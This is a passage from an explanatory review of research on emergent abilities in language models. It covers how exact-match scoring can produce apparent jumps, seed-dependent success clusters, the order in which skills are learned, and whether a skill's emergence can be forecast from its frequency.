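Even if every skill is all-or-nothing, a benchmark score can rise smoothly or jump, depending on how the questions share skills. If each of 1,000 questions needs a different quantum, and those quanta are spread widely over the list, each one adds 0.1 percentage points to the score and the curve looks smooth. The score jumps if all the questions need the same quantum and a model learns it.

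Many benchmarks probably mix the two. On MMLU, the model must answer every question in the multiple-choice format, but the knowledge it needs differs by question. We would expect scores to stay flat, jump once the model learns the format, and then climb slowly as it learns more facts. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute the sudden improvement on MMLU to the format.

A model cannot answer a question that needs several skills until it has learned the rarest of them. Scores on a test made of such questions can therefore stay flat over a wide range of model sizes, even though the models steadily gain the required skills as they get larger.

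### Can the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A common score is exact match, which gives one point if every token of the answer is right and nothing otherwise. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. Here is what that does to a ten-token answer:

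| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The first two columns change in equal steps, but the last column rises by 3 points in the first step and 25 in the final one. On a test of only 20 questions, the models at the top of the table would often score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

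Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

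They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when they used the Brier score instead, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They even made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

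This is strong evidence that you can't infer a sudden change in a model from a sudden rise in exact match. But the scoring explains less of the steepness than it seems to. If an answer has L tokens and ℓ is their average loss in nats, exact match is about e^(−Lℓ). For exact match to rise from 10% to 90%, ℓ has to fall by a factor of 22, whatever the length of the answer. If ℓ falls as N^(−0.35), close to the Chinchilla refit's exponent for parameters, that takes about 6,700 times as many parameters. On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the whole curve towards larger models without making it steeper. For the same rise to happen within a tenfold range of sizes, the exponent for those tokens would have to be at least 1.3. The loss on this task would then be falling much faster than the model's overall loss, possibly because the models learn a skill abruptly.

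A score can also improve smoothly when skills are learned suddenly, because the number of wrong digits in a sum averages over digits that depend on different skills, such as carrying. The GPT-3 experiment used four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next largest, so its results couldn't show whether a change in that gap was abrupt or gradual.

### Learning which answers are possible

Replacing accuracy with a continuous score doesn't always settle the matter. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a model gives the right option a high probability only if it concentrates its probability on the listed options and favours the correct one among them.

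Suppose a small model puts a total probability of 4% on the four options in a test question, because it hasn't learned that one of them should come next. It spreads this evenly, so the right answer gets 1%. A larger model puts 90% on the options but still spreads it evenly, so the right answer gets 22.5%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 4.6 to 1.5 nats, but accuracy is still 25%, no better than guessing. A third model also puts 90% on the options, with three quarters of that on the right one. Its loss is only another 1.1 nats lower, but its accuracy is far above chance.

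Most of the smooth improvement in this example comes from learning the format, so it provides little evidence about whether the ability to choose correctly develops gradually or suddenly.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) makes the same distinction. Listing the options in the prompt raises the total probability a model gives them, but doesn't necessarily help it pick the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options typically rise together as training compute grows. For any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude, so forecasting accuracy requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

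Some jumps also remain under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only when the model's general training loss fell below a certain level, whatever the model's size. A single list of skills also implies such a threshold. But all the questions in both tests have the same format, so the threshold may reflect that format more than the knowledge the tests are meant to measure.

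The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps, but that others remain and appear as two separate clusters of results among models that differ only in random seed.

### Same size, different outcome

Most of the evidence for such clusters comes from Zhao and colleagues. In their main experiment, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models from 200 random seeds at each size and varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer.

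At many sizes, the runs split into those that added the longer numbers well and those that failed. This split appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two heads per layer, where success first became possible. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Between those points, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

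As with single-token losses, averaging over seeds can therefore hide a jump, while a single run per size can show it at a misleading size. Suppose that the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. The average over many seeds rises in a straight line. With one run per size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, at a size that depends on luck, and a 41% chance that some model will lack the skill when a smaller one has it. On a counting task, even the average accuracy fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept getting better.

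Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously. The runs still formed two clusters, so the clustering is not an effect of exact-match scoring.

They then tried language models. Training hundreds of these from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reinitialized the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all of them scored roughly at chance or better. The larger models did so consistently with only 10%. Across runs, the distribution of the loss on the answers also had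 more than one peak, while that of the general training loss had one.

A score near zero, well below guessing, means the model failed to give valid answers. So these clusters mainly separate models that relearned the format from models that didn't, and they show much less about how knowledge or reasoning emerges.

In a third task, small language models had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which is based on sentence structure, and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two, three-layer models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had settled on the word-order rule. These low-scoring models had learned a competing method rather than simply failing to reach the next skill.

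The addition results fit the quanta hypothesis less well than they first appear to. Learning a quantum should reduce training loss, but the one-layer models had already mastered the lengths in their training data, so learning to add longer numbers reduced that loss little or not at all. The experiment shows that abilities can be all-or-nothing and depend on chance, but it doesn't show that these abilities are the units behind the scaling law.

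### Chance in the timing of ordinary training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connected the two kinds of jump more directly. They looked for the first checkpoint where each of a set of small Pythia models, with ten seeds at each size, completed a given prompt correctly. For one prompt, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. For another, it had to infer that if Henry and Phil are together and Henry gives something away, the recipient is Phil.

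On the repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. The time of success varied between seeds, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. A small model that lacks the skill at the end of training may therefore not have learned it yet, and the apparent size threshold depends partly on how long the runs last. This supports a link between training time and scale, but not the original theory's fixed learning time for each quantum.

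Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between neighbouring checkpoints, which late in training are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run. Baherwani and colleagues offer this as an answer to the metric objection, because probability is a continuous score, but it is only a partial answer. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 8 nats to zero, the first half of the fall raises the probability from 0.03% to less than 2%, and nearly all the rise comes in the second half. Plotting the loss would better test whether the model was improving before the jump.

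They also tested what causes the change by taking the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the skill and imposing them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing ability, and using more heads generally gave a larger gain. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what the skill required, apart from the right attention patterns.

A synthetic task suggests why larger models might find these patterns sooner. Each of 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits, and a one-layer transformer had to learn which three. It learned the outputs in separate jumps, in an order that varied with the random seed. Adding attention heads lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so more heads make success more likely. If each head had a 5% chance of a good starting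 point, at least one head would have one in 34% of models with 8 heads and 81% of models with 32. The share of successful runs would then rise smoothly with model size, even though each run would either succeed or fail.

Frequency is not the only thing that affects how difficult the search is. In another task, a simple rule determined each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with rows of 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps regardless of row length. This fits the view that learning time depends on a skill's difficulty as well as on how often it is useful. Baherwani and colleagues caution that their language tasks are elementary and that all their Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters.

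### Do different models learn in the same order?

If chance affects the timing this much, models might learn skills in very different orders. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested this with 91 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word or doing multi-step arithmetic. The models came from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and different training data. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

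Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between learning orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned copying first, then simple string operations and finding facts in a passage, with multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end. The correlation was 0.79 between Pythia models with 410 million and 12 billion parameters, so models of quite different sizes learn in a similar, though not identical, order.

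The result depends on the definition of learning. The average correlation was only 0.53 when a task counted as learned at half of the model's own best score, and 0.50 at 80%. The paper objects to relative thresholds because a weak model can pass one without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the absolute threshold biases the correlation upward. It groups all the tasks a model never learned at the end of that model's order, so any two orders match on the tasks that neither model learned. The tasks also vary greatly in difficulty, and almost any theory would predict that models learn copying before multi-step arithmetic. With about 20 checkpoints per model, the data show an order but can't show whether each skill arrived suddenly.

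The paper also claims that models learn composite tasks after their parts. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines adding the ending and then changing to capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite no earlier than either part. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in 3 before both.

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, reanalysed four of the released training runs and found much weaker evidence for this. At first, models seemed to agree more on the order of a composite and its part than on the order of two unrelated simple tasks. But a composite is usually harder than a simple task, so models should agree more easily on the order of such a pair whether or not one depends on the other. Wang therefore held the composite fixed and compared pairs such as "RUNNING" with capitalisation, which it needs, and "RUNNING" with translation, which it doesn't.

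| How Wang dated each task | Extra agreement compared with unrelated simple tasks | Extra agreement with the composite held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the accuracy curve | 12.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Steepest improvement | 27.8 points | −6.8 points |

The likely ranges for both figures in the last column include zero. Six composites were also trivially the same as one of their parts. For example, reversing a single letter and making it lower-case is the same as just making it lower-case. The scoring also caused some of the reversed orders. At one checkpoint, a model scored 81% when asked to give the first letter in capitals but 7% when asked to give the first letter alone, because the simpler task accepted a narrower range of answers.

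The reanalysis covers only four runs, too few to rule out an effect of dependencies between skills. It leaves the similarity between models largely intact, since by the first measure they agreed on about 90% of the comparisons between composites and their parts. But the models could be similar because the same skills are harder or less frequent for all of them, even if no skill has to be learned before another.

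### What chance does to a strict order

Random timing mostly swaps skills that are close together on the list. Suppose α is 0.4 and chance typically multiplies or divides each learning time by 1.5. A network would then learn the 110th quantum before the 100th in about 41% of runs, but the 200th before the 100th in only about 5%. If the spread is the same at every rank, the average loss keeps the same exponent, as it does for Hutter's learner.

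A skill that stays missing long after much rarer ones have arrived is a bigger problem. Wang worked out how much such gaps can change the exponent. Let n be the number of skills a network has learned and J the number it has learned before the first gap. If J grows as n^ρ, the reducible loss falls as a power of n with an exponent between

ρα and the smaller of α and ρ(α+1)

If J grows as fast as n, ρ is 1 and the exponent is α, as in the original theory. With α = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent could be anything from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how many skills the network learns beyond the first gap.

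You can't tell which network is better from the position of the first gap either. Suppose six skills account for 30, 25, 20, 15, 6 and 4% of the loss. A network with the first, second and sixth skills still has 41% of the loss left, while one with the first, third and fourth has 35% left, even though its first gap comes earlier. You could guess most of a model's common skills from its average loss, but you couldn't be sure about any particular one.

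### Forecasting a skill from its frequency

If the simplest form of the theory were right, you could forecast when a skill will appear from how often text requires it. If a skill used in one prediction in 10,000 appears after a billion training tokens, a skill used in one in a million, which is 100 times rarer, should need 100 billion. The rarer skill should also need a larger model, because the number of skills at least as common as it is about 30 times higher than for the first skill if α is 0.35, and about 70 times higher if α is 0.08. A developer who knew when a few skills had appeared could use them to calibrate the forecast, then estimate which abilities the next model will gain before training it.

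Nobody appears to have made such a forecast for a skill in ordinary text. Nam and colleagues predicted learning times for parity tasks, but they had set the frequencies themselves. No existing method reliably measures how often natural skills are used. How learning time depends on frequency is also uncertain. If learning time grew as p^(−0.81), as it did in Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, the forecast above would be about 42 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

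*What do Language Models Learn and When?* comes closest to a forecast, without using frequency. For each task, it averaged a model's internal activity over prompts the model answered correctly. It then predicted the learning curve of a left-out composite task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model, with typical errors of 7 to 20 percentage points in accuracy. When only simple tasks could be used for comparison, the errors grew by 13.5 points on average.

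But this method uses only correct answers, so it needs a model that can already do the task. It also needs the full learning curves of the other tasks. It can reconstruct how a model learned a known skill, but it can't predict a skill that no model has yet.

Because outcomes also depend on the seed, Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast should include both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Training many small models with different seeds could give some warning without an estimate of frequency. If 5 runs in 200 learn a skill at a small size, models of that size can already learn it, even though most runs fail and training one model per size would suggest that the skill emerges only at a much larger size. This method would miss skills that small models can't learn at all, which are the ones a forecast would be most useful for.
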